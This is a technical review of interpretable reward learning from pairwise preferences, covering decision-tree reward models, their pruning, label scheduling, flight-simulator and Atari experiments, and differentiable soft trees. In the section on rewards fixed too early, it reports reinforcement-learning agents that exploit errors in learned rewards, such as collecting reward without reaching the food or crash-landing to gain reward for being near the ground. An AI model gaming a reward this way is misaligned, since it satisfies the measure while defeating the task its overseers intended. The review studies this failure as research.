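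The evidence for DT-PBO concerns single items. Leenders and colleagues tested it on eight standard mathematical functions with two to six inputs, where the "favourite" is the input with the highest value. An error-free oracle labelled the comparisons. Each run began with 20 comparisons, and the method being tested then chose 200 more. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. They compared the tree with two versions of a Gaussian process, the standard model for this task. With its usual settings, a Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs have similar values.

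The tree did better than both Gaussian processes on three functions (De Jong, Hölder and Schwefel) and was within one standard deviation of them on three more (Branin, Levy and Michalewicz). It was clearly worse than the better Gaussian process on Rosenbrock and Hartmann, which are both smooth. Trees thus seem to suit functions with abrupt changes, although the tree had no lead on Michalewicz, which is more rugged than Schwefel by the paper's own measure. The tree also did poorly on Rosenbrock and Levy once they had more than seven or eight inputs. Rosenbrock has a thin ridge of near-optimal points along which the inputs have to change together, and an axis-aligned tree needs many small boxes to follow it.

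A full run took 11 to 17 seconds with the tree, compared with 96 to 436 seconds with one Gaussian process and 1,091 to 4,371 seconds with the other.

Results on human judgements were similar. The tree predicted 88.8% of held-out comparisons from people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and a Gaussian process predicted 89.5%. In a medical task, where the labels mark which of two patient messages is more urgent, a tree using features extracted by a language model reached 69.9% accuracy, against 65.0% for the language model alone. None of these tests compares split criteria, so they don't show whether the consistency score is better than squared error or a count of wrong comparisons.

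### Pruning the tree

DT-PBO's trees stop growing when no useful pairs remain. Reward trees can grow much too large to read comfortably, so the algorithm prunes them afterwards.

Bewley and Lecue let the tree grow to 100 leaves and then undo the splits one at a time, latest first, until a single leaf remains. At each size they measure the error of Thurstone's full formula on the labels and add a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, then keep the tree with the lowest total. Pruning is the first stage where their method checks the tree against the labels. The final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to the size of the penalty. They could have tuned the penalty for each task, but they used one value throughout to avoid cherry-picking.

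In the later method, the order of removal no longer has to mirror the order of growth. At each step, Bewley and colleagues look at the splits whose two branches both end in leaves and remove the one whose loss does least damage to the count of wrong comparisons. From the resulting series of ever smaller trees, they choose the one that minimises

$$\text{wrong comparisons} + \alpha \times \text{number of leaves}.$$

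Pruning can shrink the tree even when $\alpha$ is zero. With squared error, a split never makes the fit worse, so there would be no reason to prune without a penalty. But a split's effect on the number of wrong comparisons depends on which other splits are present. An early split may have corrected a comparison that a later split elsewhere in the tree would have corrected anyway. Removing the early split then doesn't increase the number of wrong comparisons, and reduces it if that split was also causing an error elsewhere.

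The aircraft experiments used a penalty of $\alpha = 0.005$ per leaf, but the paper leaves unclear what the penalty is added to. Its formula counts wrong comparisons, while its results give them as a fraction, with 0.5 for random guessing. If the penalty is added to the fraction, a leaf is worth keeping only if it corrects more than five comparisons in 1,000, which favors small trees. If it is added to the raw count, 100 leaves add only as much as half a wrong comparison, so the penalty does little more than break ties between trees with the same number of errors. Anyone reimplementing the method would need to settle which version to use.

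Both versions also prune the tree using the same comparisons they used to grow it. Classical regression tree methods usually set the penalty by testing on held-out data, which would reveal splits that fit only noise. Pruning makes the tree easier to read and should also reduce the risk of causal confusion, in which the model rewards a feature that merely accompanied good behaviour. Bewley and colleagues cite earlier work that found this risk was lower for smaller reward models.

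### The aircraft experiments

The main test of the two reward-tree criteria used a flight simulator. The agent controls a fast jet's pitch, roll, yaw and thrust about once a second and has to manoeuvre relative to a second aircraft, the reference jet. Bewley and colleagues hope eventually to capture the judgement of expert pilots, who recognise good handling but can't always explain it. But all the labels in these experiments came from oracles.

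In Follow, the first of three tasks, the reference jet flies straight and level, opposite to the agent's initial heading, and the agent has 20 steps to turn round and join its path. The oracle's reward is a weighted sum of the distance between the jets, their closing speed and the tilt between them. In Chase, the reference jet flies erratically for 20 steps. The agent should stay upright, keep the other jet in view at a distance of 20, and stay above an altitude of 50, with a penalty of 100 for every step below it. In Land, the reference jet marks the ideal landing position on a runway, and the agent has up to 25 steps to approach it from a random starting position. The oracle's reward has 15 terms, including g-force, heading and four all-or-nothing penalties.

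The researchers worked with aerospace engineers to draw up 30 features that could be used in the tree. All three oracles used some of these features, so a good reward was possible in principle, but the algorithm had to find the relevant ones.

Each run lasted 200 episodes and used 1,000 comparisons. After every episode, an error-free oracle compared the new trajectory with randomly chosen earlier ones, and the algorithm rebuilt the tree from scratch. The agent chose its actions by planning ten steps ahead with a neural-network model of the aircraft's motion, which the researchers had trained on random flights. As a baseline, they replaced the tree with a neural-network reward model that had three layers of 256 units, and kept the rest of the procedure as similar as possible. They ran every combination ten times.

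To measure success, they used the *oracle regret ratio*:

$$\frac{G_{\text{oracle}} - G_{\text{learned}}}{G_{\text{oracle}} - G_{\text{random}}}.$$

All three returns are calculated with the oracle's reward. $G_{\text{oracle}}$ is the return of an agent that plans with that reward directly, $G_{\text{learned}}$ that of an agent that plans with the learned reward, and $G_{\text{random}}$ that of a random policy. If the first agent scores −100 and the random policy −600, a ratio of 0.12 means that the agent with the learned reward scores −160. Zero is as good as direct access to the oracle's reward, and a negative ratio is better. (The 2023 paper defines the ratio with average returns and the 2022 paper with medians, but both report the same figures.)

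The table gives the median of the ten runs, with the best run in brackets.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, wrong comparisons | Tree, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

On every task, the neural network had the lowest median, and the tree built by counting wrong comparisons beat the one built with squared error. On Follow and Chase, the gap between the two trees was larger than the gap between the better tree and the neural network. On Land, the two trees were almost level, and the best single run with squared error was slightly ahead.

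The negative ratios look odd, since no reward should be better than the true one. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned reward sometimes guides the agent better along the way. This is plausible for an agent that plans only ten steps ahead, because a reward that favours early progress can make up for its short horizon.

The trees did worst on Follow, the simplest task. Its true reward is linear, and a tree has to approximate a slope with a series of steps. The rewards for Chase and Land have sudden jumps, which suit a tree better. Bewley and colleagues propose that the gap between trees and neural networks narrows as the true reward becomes more complex, but they say that this needs further experiments, and the three tasks also differ in many other ways.

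The agents' flights largely agreed with these figures. The researchers plotted 500 trajectories from the best run of each combination. On Follow, flights from the wrong-comparison tree were almost indistinguishable from the neural network's, despite the difference in regret. With the squared-error tree, the agent sometimes failed to reach the reference jet or to level out after the turn. On Chase, the agent with the wrong-comparison tree dropped below the safe altitude in only 8 of 500 flights.

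One side experiment complicates the ranking of the criteria. On Follow, Bewley and colleagues replaced the planning agent with one that learns purely by trial and error, which needed about 50,000 episodes instead of 200 to do equally well. With this agent, the squared-error tree seemed to be the best reward model in short runs and the worst in long ones. The researchers did not have time to test this on the other tasks.

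### Tree size, label errors and smaller budgets

The trees ended up with about 20 leaves on all three tasks, far below the limit of 100. Trees grown by squared error expanded quickly at first and then levelled off or shrank. Trees grown to reduce wrong comparisons expanded more slowly, which Bewley and colleagues take as a sign that they are less likely to overfit when there are few labels. The researchers used the same penalty for all tasks and think tuning it for each task might improve the results.

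They also varied the conditions, with five runs for each setting, and found both types of reward fairly robust. Cutting either the comparisons or the trajectories to a quarter of the usual number caused no major drop in performance, and going beyond 1,000 comparisons or 200 trajectories helped little. Label error rates of up to about 20% did little harm. The neural network stayed ahead in most settings, but its lead tended to shrink as conditions got worse. The main exception was the ranking of trajectories under noisy labels, where the trees did not catch up.

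The result on label errors is less reassuring than it seems. The researchers produced errors by raising the temperature in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the oracle mostly erred on pairs with similar returns, where a mistake matters least. People who misunderstand the task or stop paying attention can also misjudge pairs with very different returns.

### Better predictions without a better policy

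On Follow and Land, the trees whose splits were chosen to reduce wrongly predicted comparisons predicted the direction of the oracle's preferences more accurately than the neural networks did, but agents trained on those trees had higher regret. Bewley and colleagues conclude that reproducing preferences and learning a good policy are related but different problems.

The measurement may partly explain this result. The algorithm chose the tree's splits to minimise this count, whereas the neural network was trained on the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Each model was also judged on comparisons between its own agent's trajectories. Agents that fly well produce many similar flights, which are harder to rank, so the neural network may have faced harder comparisons.

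But trees that predict the same comparisons equally well can lead agents to behave differently. In the earlier example, distance thresholds of 1 and 3 both predict all three comparisons correctly. An agent trained with the threshold at 3 has no reason to move closer than that, while one trained with the threshold at 1 does. The predictions depend only on each trajectory's total reward, whereas an agent responds to the reward at each step and may seek out states that rarely appear in the labelled trajectories.

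Bewley and colleagues generated 200 more trajectories per task, ranging from nearly optimal to barely better than random, to compare the rewards on common data. The wrong-comparison trees generally matched the oracle more closely than the squared-error trees did, and the neural networks were sometimes slightly closer than either. Rewards whose rankings of these trajectories differed more from the oracle's tended to produce worse policies, but there were exceptions.

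## Growing a tree on fixed data and growing it while the agent learns

Bewley and Lecue tried two ways of supplying trajectories for labelling, which differ in whether the labeller gets to judge the states that the agent seeks out. In the offline setting, the trajectories are fixed before labelling starts. The algorithm can only choose which pairs to show, and the agent starts training once the tree is finished. In the online setting, the agent trains on the current tree while labelling continues, and its own episodes supply the new trajectories. If the tree rewards undesirable behaviour, the agent will probably adopt it, and the labeller will see it.

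The offline setting is easier to organise because many people can label the same collection whenever it suits them. An online labeller has to keep pace with the agent. When Bewley and colleagues ran their aircraft task with an agent that learns by trial and error, 50,000 episodes took nine hours. They used an oracle instead of a human labeller, but point out that a person would have spent most of that time waiting, several minutes at a stretch, for the next batch of comparisons. Runs with their planning agent took 25 minutes to an hour.

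### One online cycle

In Bewley and Lecue's experiments, one cycle covers ten episodes and goes as follows.

1. The agent runs ten episodes and updates its policy with rewards from the current tree. The algorithm stores each trajectory and counts its steps in each leaf.
2. The algorithm works out how many labels this batch should get and draws that many pairs. Every pair includes at least one of the ten new trajectories.
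3. The labeller, a person or an oracle, compares the two trajectories in each pair.
4. The algorithm recalculates the scores of all labelled trajectories. Old scores can change too, because they depend on how a trajectory's former opponents have done since.
5. The algorithm adds splits to the existing tree and then prunes it.
6. The agent keeps its policy and carries on training with the new tree.

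The first tree is a single leaf with a reward of 0, so the agent learns nothing about the task in its first ten episodes and acts more or less at random. Labelling stops once the agent has produced a preset number of trajectories, and the agent then trains for some more episodes on the final tree.

A changing reward is a problem for an agent that learns by trial and error, because rewards from older trees have shaped its policy. This is one reason Bewley and colleagues give for switching to a planning agent. An aircraft's motion doesn't depend on the reward, so the agent's model of that motion stays valid when the tree changes, and the agent can plan with the new rewards straight away.

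### Choosing pairs by optimistic returns

A hundred trajectories form 4,950 pairs, and 600 labels cover only about 12% of them. Bewley and Lecue favour pairs whose trajectories might turn out to be very good. For each trajectory they calculate an optimistic return, which is the return that the tree predicts plus a bonus for uncertainty:

$$u(\tau) = \sum_l n_l(\tau)\, r_l + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_l n_l(\tau)^2\, \Sigma_{ll}}.$$

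The square root is the standard deviation of the predicted return, and $\lambda$ is set to 2. A pair of trajectories is available if nobody has compared it yet and at least one of its trajectories already has a label. Each available pair's weight is the sum of its two optimistic returns minus the lowest such sum among the available pairs. The probability of drawing a pair is proportional to its weight.

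Suppose the agent produces two more trajectories after the labeller has compared A, B and C. D spends all ten steps in the near leaf, and E spends all ten in the far leaf.

| Trajectory | Predicted return | Standard deviation | Optimistic return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| C | −0.29 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| D | 0.43 | 0.54 | 1.50 |
| E | −0.37 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

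Six pairs are available, since D and E can't yet be compared with each other. The algorithm draws A and D 37% of the time, B and D 25%, C and D 24%, A and E 13%, and B and E about 1%. It has no chance of drawing C and E. The next comparison therefore includes D 86% of the time. If D only looks good because the tree's reward estimate for the near leaf is too high, that comparison has a good chance of revealing the error.

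Bewley and Lecue give three reasons for this optimism. Labels reduce uncertainty most where it is high. Optimism also exposes trajectories whose reward the tree overestimates, which should make the reward more conservative. And it concentrates labels on telling good behaviour from very good behaviour, so that the agent doesn't settle for mediocrity.

The bonus is an odd measure of uncertainty, though. In most methods of this type, the bonus shrinks as data accumulate, but this one is calculated from leaf variances, which may not shrink. C's optimistic return almost equals B's because C spends nine steps in the more mixed leaf, and only a better split would reliably change that.

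It isn't clear how much the selection helps, because Bewley and Lecue did not compare it with random pairs. During their survey of 62 people they didn't update the tree, so every trajectory kept the same optimistic return and the pairs were in effect random. They think that updates would have improved the results. In the 2022 revision, Bewley and colleagues compared each new trajectory with randomly chosen earlier ones and found that this worked satisfactorily. They suggest that better selection might have helped in Chase. The ideal distance between the two jets there is 20, but the lowest distance threshold in their best tree was 43.3, possibly because too few comparisons depended on smaller distances.

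### A schedule for the labels

If labels arrive at a steady rate while the collection grows, early trajectories get far more than their share, and most of the labels would concern the behaviour of a nearly untrained agent. Suppose the labeller answers six questions after each of 100 episodes, on pairs drawn at random from all the trajectories so far. A pair whose later trajectory is the tenth is available in 91 of these rounds, and in the first of them it is one of only 45 pairs. It would receive about 1.2 labels on average if repeats were allowed. A pair that includes the hundredth trajectory is available only once, as one of 4,950 pairs, and would receive about 0.001 labels on average.

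Bewley and Lecue correct this with batches that grow. If $k_{\max}$ is the total number of labels, $n_{\max}$ the final number of trajectories and $f$ the number of trajectories per batch, then batch $b$ gets

$$k_b = \mathrm{round}\left(k_{\max}\, \frac{f^2(2b-1) - f}{n_{\max}(n_{\max}-1)}\right)$$

labels. The numerator of the fraction is twice the number of pairs that include at least one new trajectory, and the denominator is twice the number of all pairs. Each batch therefore gets labels in proportion to the pairs it adds.

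With 600 labels and 100 trajectories in batches of ten, the first batch contains 45 pairs, and the formula gives it $600 \times 90 / 9{,}900$, or about 5 labels. Trajectories in the last batch can be paired with each other or with any of the 90 earlier ones, which makes 945 pairs and about 115 labels.

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
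| Labels | 5 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 54 | 66 | 78 | 90 | 102 | 115 |

In every batch, about one pair in eight or nine gets a label, and each trajectory takes part in 12 comparisons on average. Optimistic selection then shifts this even coverage towards promising trajectories. However, the first trees are grown from very few labels, and half of the label budget is still unused after 70 episodes.

The simpler 2022 procedure brings back some of the old bias. It uses 1,000 labels over 200 episodes, or about five per new trajectory. The last trajectory is in only those five comparisons, while the first is repeatedly compared with later trajectories and ends up in about 23 comparisons on average. Bewley and colleagues didn't test another schedule, so it is unknown whether this did any harm.

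### Editing the tree or regrowing it

Bewley and Lecue start each update from the existing tree. Pruning undoes the latest splits first, so the algorithm can correct a recent mistake fairly easily. However, it can remove the top split only by collapsing the whole tree into one leaf. In the schedule above, that split may be based on about five labels for nearly random behaviour.

In the example with A, B and C, squared error favours a first split on speed, though distance explains all three labels better. If later labels confirm that distance is what matters, an edited tree still tests speed first and must test distance separately in each branch. The extra leaves add to the size penalty, which makes the correction less likely.

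In 2022, Bewley and colleagues reported that starting from the existing tree caused "lock-in to poor initial solutions", so they regrow it from a single leaf after every episode. They give no figures for the lock-in, and since they changed several other parts of the method at the same time, their results don't show how much regrowing contributed. But the explanation fits how the original pruning works, and rebuilding a tree takes little effort compared with collecting the labels.

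Regrowing a tree does make its changes harder to follow. When the algorithm edits a tree instead, many leaves survive from one version to the next, so a person can track a leaf's reward over time and list the leaves that split or merged. Bewley and Lecue describe this traceability as a major advantage for monitoring and debugging. A leaf in a regrown tree has no defined predecessor. If two candidates for the top split are almost equally good, a few new labels can reverse their order and rearrange everything below, even though the predicted rewards hardly change. Anyone who checked the old tree then has to read the whole new one.

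The problem eases as the data grow. Towards the end of a run, an episode adds five labels to almost a thousand, and Bewley and colleagues found that the rules tended to stabilise. They also suggest measuring how similar the reward functions are at successive checkpoints. That would show how much the rewards had changed, but not which rule caused the change.

### The four-environment study

Bewley and Lecue tested their original method, which edits the tree, on four simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and holds it there. In LunarLander, it lands a craft gently on a pad. FoodLava is a square maze with "lava" along one side and "food" in a corner. In RoboCar, a car has to reach a goal without hitting any of four obstacles, and the goal moves from episode to episode.

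For the offline experiments, they first trained a pilot agent on each task's true reward and kept all the trajectories from its training, between 200 and 1,000 per task. They fitted a tree to labels on these trajectories, trained a new agent on the tree, and measured that agent's return under the true reward. They rightly call the pilot agents "somewhat contrived", since anyone who has the true reward doesn't need to learn one. Using pilot agents also guaranteed that the trajectories included good behaviour.

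The oracle gave 600 labels per task, all correct, and expressed each preference as a probability of 0.9. The 62 survey participants came from computer science and engineering research groups and from the authors' other contacts. Each rated ten pairs per task on a scale from 0 to 10, for a total of 620 labels per task. In the online experiments with human labels, a single participant, one of the authors, gave about 600 labels per run. Bewley and Lecue estimate that 600 labels take a person about an hour.

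| Setting and labeller | Pendulum | LunarLander | FoodLava | RoboCar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, oracle | Matched the pilot | Slightly below the pilot | Slightly below the pilot | Matched the pilot |
| Offline, 62 people | Slightly below the oracle result | Slightly below the oracle result | Failed | Failed |
| Online, oracle | Slightly above offline | Slightly below offline | Slightly above offline | Slightly below offline |
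| Online, one person, first run | Not tried | Crash landings | Sometimes stopped short of the food | Not tried |
| Online, one person, second run | Not tried | Almost matched the pilot | Almost matched the pilot | Not tried |

A few hundred labels from an oracle were enough to train agents that did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, and it mattered little whether the data were fixed or collected while the agent learned. With human labels, the results depended on the task, and the participants' ranking of the tasks by how hard they were to judge predicted where the method would work. In both offline failures, the tree rewarded things that had merely accompanied success in the pilot's trajectories.

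Each offline result in the table comes from a single tree. Bewley and Lecue trained five agents with each result's tree, so the spread between them reflects only the randomness of the agents' learning. The online oracle results are more reliable because each of the five agents had its own tree.

The offline results also don't isolate the effect of human judgement. The oracle runs used optimistic selection and updated the tree ten times, while the survey used random pairs and updated the tree once, at the end. The oracle's choices between the same trajectories produced good rewards for RoboCar and FoodLava, so the trajectories alone can't explain the failures. Inconsistent answers, uninformative pairs, or both may have contributed.

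### When the reward stopped changing too early

In the first online runs with a human labeller, Bewley and Lecue fixed the tree after 100 episodes, as they had with the oracle. The agents soon earned high returns according to the tree, but their true returns gradually fell after episode 100.

In FoodLava, the leaf with the highest reward surrounded the food but also covered some of the floor outside it. The agent could collect the full reward without reaching the food, and sometimes did. In LunarLander, the tree gave a high reward for being near the ground, whatever the craft's vertical speed. The agent learned to come down fast, and the simulator counted its landings as crashes. Both rewards were roughly right and might have been good enough for an agent trained less thoroughly. With further training, the agents learned to exploit the errors in these rewards after labelling had ended.

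The second runs spread the same number of labels over 300 episodes in FoodLava and 190 in LunarLander. By the schedule's formula, the second FoodLava run had used only about 66 of its 600 labels by episode 100, and the second LunarLander run had used about 165. The rest arrived during the part of training in which the first runs had gone wrong, so the labeller could react to each new bad behaviour.

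In FoodLava, the tree's best leaf no longer extended beyond the food, and the agent reliably entered the food area. In LunarLander, the tree rewarded a slow descent and penalised downward speeds above 0.55, so the agent slowed down as it approached the ground. True returns almost matched the pilots', and Bewley and Lecue saw no sign of the earlier decline.

The mechanism is plausible, and the two trees for each task differ in the way it predicts. But the comparison is a weak test of whether timing matters. There was only one run per schedule and task, and two runs of the same procedure can differ by chance. The participant was also an author who had watched the first runs fail, and someone who has just seen a craft crash repeatedly may well pay more attention to its speed the next time, whatever the schedule.

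The second runs also tested the finished trees over fewer episodes. Total training was the same, so fixing the trees later left 100 episodes instead of 300 in FoodLava and only 10 instead of 100 in LunarLander. The decline in the first runs was gradual, so ten episodes without one are very weak evidence that the second LunarLander tree would have kept working well. The 100 episodes in FoodLava are better evidence for the second tree there.

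With oracle labels, Bewley and Lecue fixed the FoodLava and LunarLander trees after 100 episodes too, and the agents did about as well as in the offline setting. So 100 episodes can be enough, at least when the labels contain no mistakes. A person may need longer because small differences, such as stopping just outside the food, are easy to miss until the agent makes a habit of them. To test this, several labellers would need to use both schedules in random order, with equally long training after the tree is fixed.

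Bewley and Lecue also expect online learning to reduce the errors that spoiled the offline survey results. The FoodLava results give some support for this, since learning failed with the survey's labels and eventually succeeded online. But the labellers, the selection of pairs and the trajectories all differed between the two experiments, and nobody tried RoboCar online with human labels.

### Letting the leaves choose the next comparison

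Quadt, Čule and colleagues give the tree a larger part in choosing questions, though for a different kind of problem, in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (October 2026). Their method looks for the best compromise between conflicting goals, such as making a car both light and safe. An evolutionary algorithm maintains a population of candidate designs, and a decision-maker compares a few pairs at intervals. The algorithm builds a DT-PBO tree from the answers, with splits that separate winners from losers, and then steers the population towards the best leaf.

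Each leaf has an estimated value and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. To choose a question, the algorithm scores pairs of leaves by the expected value of the better option. This favours leaves that are good or might turn out to be good. Two designs from the same leaf have the same estimated value, so this score can't be used to judge whether comparing them is worthwhile. Quadt and colleagues therefore add a second term, the amount by which the answer is expected to change the score of the leaf's best split. They use this term only within the leaf that currently ranks highest. The original *DT-PBO* had no such term and ignored uncertainty about the tree's structure when it chose between leaves. Once the algorithm has picked the leaves, it picks the designs within them at random.

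The experiments used only artificial decision-makers, which answered 8 to 20 questions depending on the number of goals. On problems with five goals, the method found a better single design than a Gaussian-process method in 52 of 80 cases and a worse one in 10. Its final population was worse on average in 55 cases and better in 9, because it narrowed the search more cautiously. The other methods often settled on a small region that didn't contain the decision-maker's favourite design.

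That last result resembles fixing a reward early, because the search commits to a preference model that is only roughly right. Quadt and colleagues guard against this by keeping an archive of designs from outside the favoured region, so the algorithm can still ask about other leaves and change direction. An online reward tree has a similar archive in its stored trajectories, but Bewley and Lecue require every pair to include a recent trajectory, so two old ones can no longer be paired with each other.

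The selection method, like DT-PBO's split score, would be hard to transfer to control because a trajectory usually passes through several leaves. Scoring recorded pairs by the expected return of the better trajectory would be easy, but the method's second term relies on comparisons that fall entirely within one leaf, and whole trajectories rarely do. One possible workaround is to ask about behaviour that no agent has produced. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) collects preferences over imagined trajectories, many of which may be physically impossible, and picks pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. However, it learns a linear reward rather than a tree.

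The finished tree also has to meet a higher standard when it is used for control. In a car-design example, Quadt and colleagues' tree assigned its highest value to designs above a certain weight, although the decision-maker wanted a light car. Heavier designs were better in that population because the extra weight gave more protection in a crash. This does no harm in their algorithm, which uses the tree only to choose among designs that are already efficient compromises. An agent that received the same tree as its reward would have a reason to add weight even when doing so gave no extra protection.

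## Differentiable trees trained by gradient descent

Some methods grow trees in stages because a hard split has no useful gradient. Kalra and Brown avoid this problem by training a soft tree, so gradient descent can adjust all the splits and leaf rewards together.

Node $i$ sends an input $x$ to the left with probability

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

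The vector $w_i$ holds one weight per feature, and $b_i$ acts as a threshold. Where $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ equals zero, the input goes left with probability one half. The sharpness parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly the probability approaches 0 or 1 on either side of that boundary, and a very large $\beta$ makes the split almost hard.

The probability of reaching leaf $l$, written $P_l(x)$, is the product of the branch probabilities along the path to it, with $p_i$ for each left turn and $1-p_i$ for each right turn. The soft output weights each leaf reward $r_l$ by this probability:

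$$r(x) = \sum_l P_l(x)\, r_l.$$

A tree of depth $d$ has $2^d - 1$ internal nodes and $2^d$ leaves, and every input reaches every leaf with some probability.

### One input in a tree of depth 2

For example, an input might have a distance to the goal of 0.5 and a speed of 1, with $\beta$ set to 2. The root computes 1 minus distance, so it sends the input left, to the near side, with probability $\sigma(2 \times 0.5)$, or 0.731. The next node on the near side computes 2 minus speed and sends the input left, to the slow side, with probability $\sigma(2 \times 1)$, or 0.881. The next node on the far side has an oblique split, speed minus distance, and sends the input left with probability 0.731.

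| Leaf | Probability of reaching it | Leaf reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near and slow | 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.644 | 1.0 | 0.644 |
| Near and fast | 0.731 × 0.119 = 0.087 | 0.4 | 0.035 |
| Far, speed above distance | 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.197 | 0.3 | 0.059 |
| Far, speed below distance | 0.269 × 0.269 = 0.072 | 0 | 0 |

The soft output is 0.738, while the maximum-path output is 1.0, the reward of the most probable leaf. Raising $\beta$ to 10 brings the soft output to 0.995.

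Now move the root's threshold from 1 to 0.99. In a hard tree this would change nothing for our input, but here the soft output falls from 0.738 to 0.735. Gradient descent needs only a slope of this kind. If $z_i$ is the number inside $\sigma$ at node $i$, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_i} = P_i(x)\; p_i(1-p_i)\; (V_{\text{left}} - V_{\text{right}}),$$

where $P_i(x)$ is the probability of reaching the node, and the two $V$s are the average rewards below its left and right branches. At the root they are 0.928 and 0.219. A node therefore stops learning if hardly any inputs reach it, if it already sends them all the same way, or if both branches pay the same. Each of these matters for the failures described below.

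### Training on whole trajectories

To train the tree, Kalra and Brown add up the soft outputs along each trajectory to get its return $G$, and minimise the Bradley-Terry loss

$$\sum_{i \succ j} \log\left(1 + e^{-(G(\tau_i) - G(\tau_j))}\right).$$

Bewley and colleagues minimise the same formula in the first stage of their revised method, but they solve for trajectory scores instead of the weights and leaf rewards of a differentiable tree.

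Gradient descent changes how the credit for a comparison spreads over the steps. Suppose the tree currently gives the preferred trajectory a probability of 0.7. The loss then pulls the reward of each of its steps up with a strength of 0.3, and pulls the reward of each step in the other trajectory down with the same strength. This is much like the equal division in staged growth, except that the pulls cancel wherever the two trajectories spend the same amount of time. In the three-trajectory example, A spends eight steps near the goal and two far away, while B spends five and five. With nearly hard splits, the label "A over B" raises the near leaf's reward and lowers the far leaf's by equal amounts. Under Bewley and Lecue's averaging, A's two far steps would raise the far leaf's reward. Here B's five far steps outweigh them, so the two leaves' rewards don't shrink towards each other.

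### Two kinds of leaf

Kalra and Brown tried two designs for the leaf rewards, and both constrain them by requiring the user to specify something about the reward in advance.

With a *multi-class* leaf, the user lists the possible reward values, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the leaf learns a probability for each. During training, its reward is the average of the listed values under those probabilities. In the maximum-path output, it is the single most probable value. An *interpolation* leaf needs only a minimum and a maximum. It learns a number $q$ between 0 and 1 and pays

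$$r_l = R_{\min} + q\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min}).$$

The researchers compared the two designs on small grids in which every square showed a handwritten digit from MNIST. The digit's value was the true reward, and an oracle labelled pairs of trajectories. With the digits 0 to 3, a tree of depth 2 has one leaf for each digit. The interpolation leaves came close to the four true values. The multi-class leaves failed to specialise. The most probable value was 0 in two of them and 3 in the other two, and all three internal nodes had learned almost the same visual feature. Agents trained on the soft output earned 98.1% of the best possible return with interpolation leaves and 71.7% with multi-class leaves.

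Kalra and Brown conclude that classification is a poor way to frame the problem, but they don't identify a mechanism. A possible mechanism is that the loss depends on a leaf only through its average reward. A leaf whose average should be 1 can put all its probability on 1, or two thirds on 0 and one third on 3, and the loss is the same. Training also favours the extremes. If a leaf starts with equal probabilities and training raises its average, the gradient is three times as strong on the value 3 as on the value 2. When training lowers the average, it favours 0 over 1 in the same way. Adam, the optimiser that Kalra and Brown used, evens out such differences, so this is probably only part of the explanation. Once two neighbouring leaves have the same average reward, the gradient at the node above them is zero. Training then doesn't push that node to separate its inputs, and the tree behaves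 as if it had a single split.

The soft outputs of both designs can represent exactly the same rewards, because a weighted average of 0, 1, 2 and 3 can take any value in between. The multi-class tree's failure must therefore come from training. On a simpler grid with only the digits 0 and 1, the two designs have the same formula for the soft output, yet the reported returns were 92.4% for multi-class leaves and 99.98% for interpolation leaves. Some of the 26-point gap on the larger task may therefore be due to chance or to training settings. But interpolation leaves also did better with all ten digits and a tree of depth 4 (97.3% to 79.6%).

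Kalra and Brown treat the range of an interpolation leaf as a free choice, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the best policy. During fitting, however, the range also limits the preference probabilities the tree can predict. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a hard tree with the near-far split can give A at most a 0.95 probability of being preferred to B. With a range of 0 to 3, the maximum is 0.9999. The limit matters less for long trajectories, whose returns can differ by more. Adding a constant can also change the best policy when episodes can end early. All the ranges in these experiments start at 0, so in Atari games, which end when the player runs out of lives, the agent has an incentive to survive that didn't come from the labels.

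### Splits for images

For the digit grids, a split is a weighted sum of all 784 pixels. Displaying each weight at its pixel's position produces a picture that people can interpret. Frosst and Hinton did this for a soft tree they had trained to classify the same kind of digits. One node near the bottom separated 3s from 8s, and its picture showed two areas where extra strokes would close the open side of a 3.

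An Atari input is much larger, a stack of four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The ball in Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with it, can also be almost anywhere on the screen, so a fixed template would be of little use. Kalra and Brown therefore put a small neural network inside each node:

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\text{LeakyReLU}(\text{Conv}(x)) \cdot w_i + b_i\big).$$

The convolution slides a window of 7 by 7 pixels across the frames, two pixels at a time, and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The leaky ReLU keeps positive results unchanged and shrinks negative ones, and a weighted sum of the results then sets the branch probability. Such a node can respond to a small pattern wherever it occurs, but no single picture shows its rule, so the researchers have to infer it from the frames the node sends down each branch. Every node takes the raw frames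 as input, as in Frosst and Hinton's tree, so a person can study one split without first working out what the nodes above it compute.

On the grid with digits 0 to 3, Kalra and Brown tried linear and convolutional nodes and found them about equally interpretable, but the resulting trees differed. The root separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s with linear nodes, and 1s and 3s from 0s and 2s with convolutional nodes. Neither grouping follows the order of the rewards, and both can lead to a correct leaf for every digit. The top split of a soft tree may therefore reflect which shapes were easy to tell apart, and is weak evidence of what the labeller valued most.

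### Leaves that no frame reaches

Kalra and Brown used an existing public set of preferences to train four-leaf trees for two Atari games, Breakout and the shooting game Beam Rider. When they inspected the trees, they found that both lower nodes in the Breakout tree sent every frame left, leaving two of the four leaves unreachable. One leaf in the Beam Rider tree was also unreachable.

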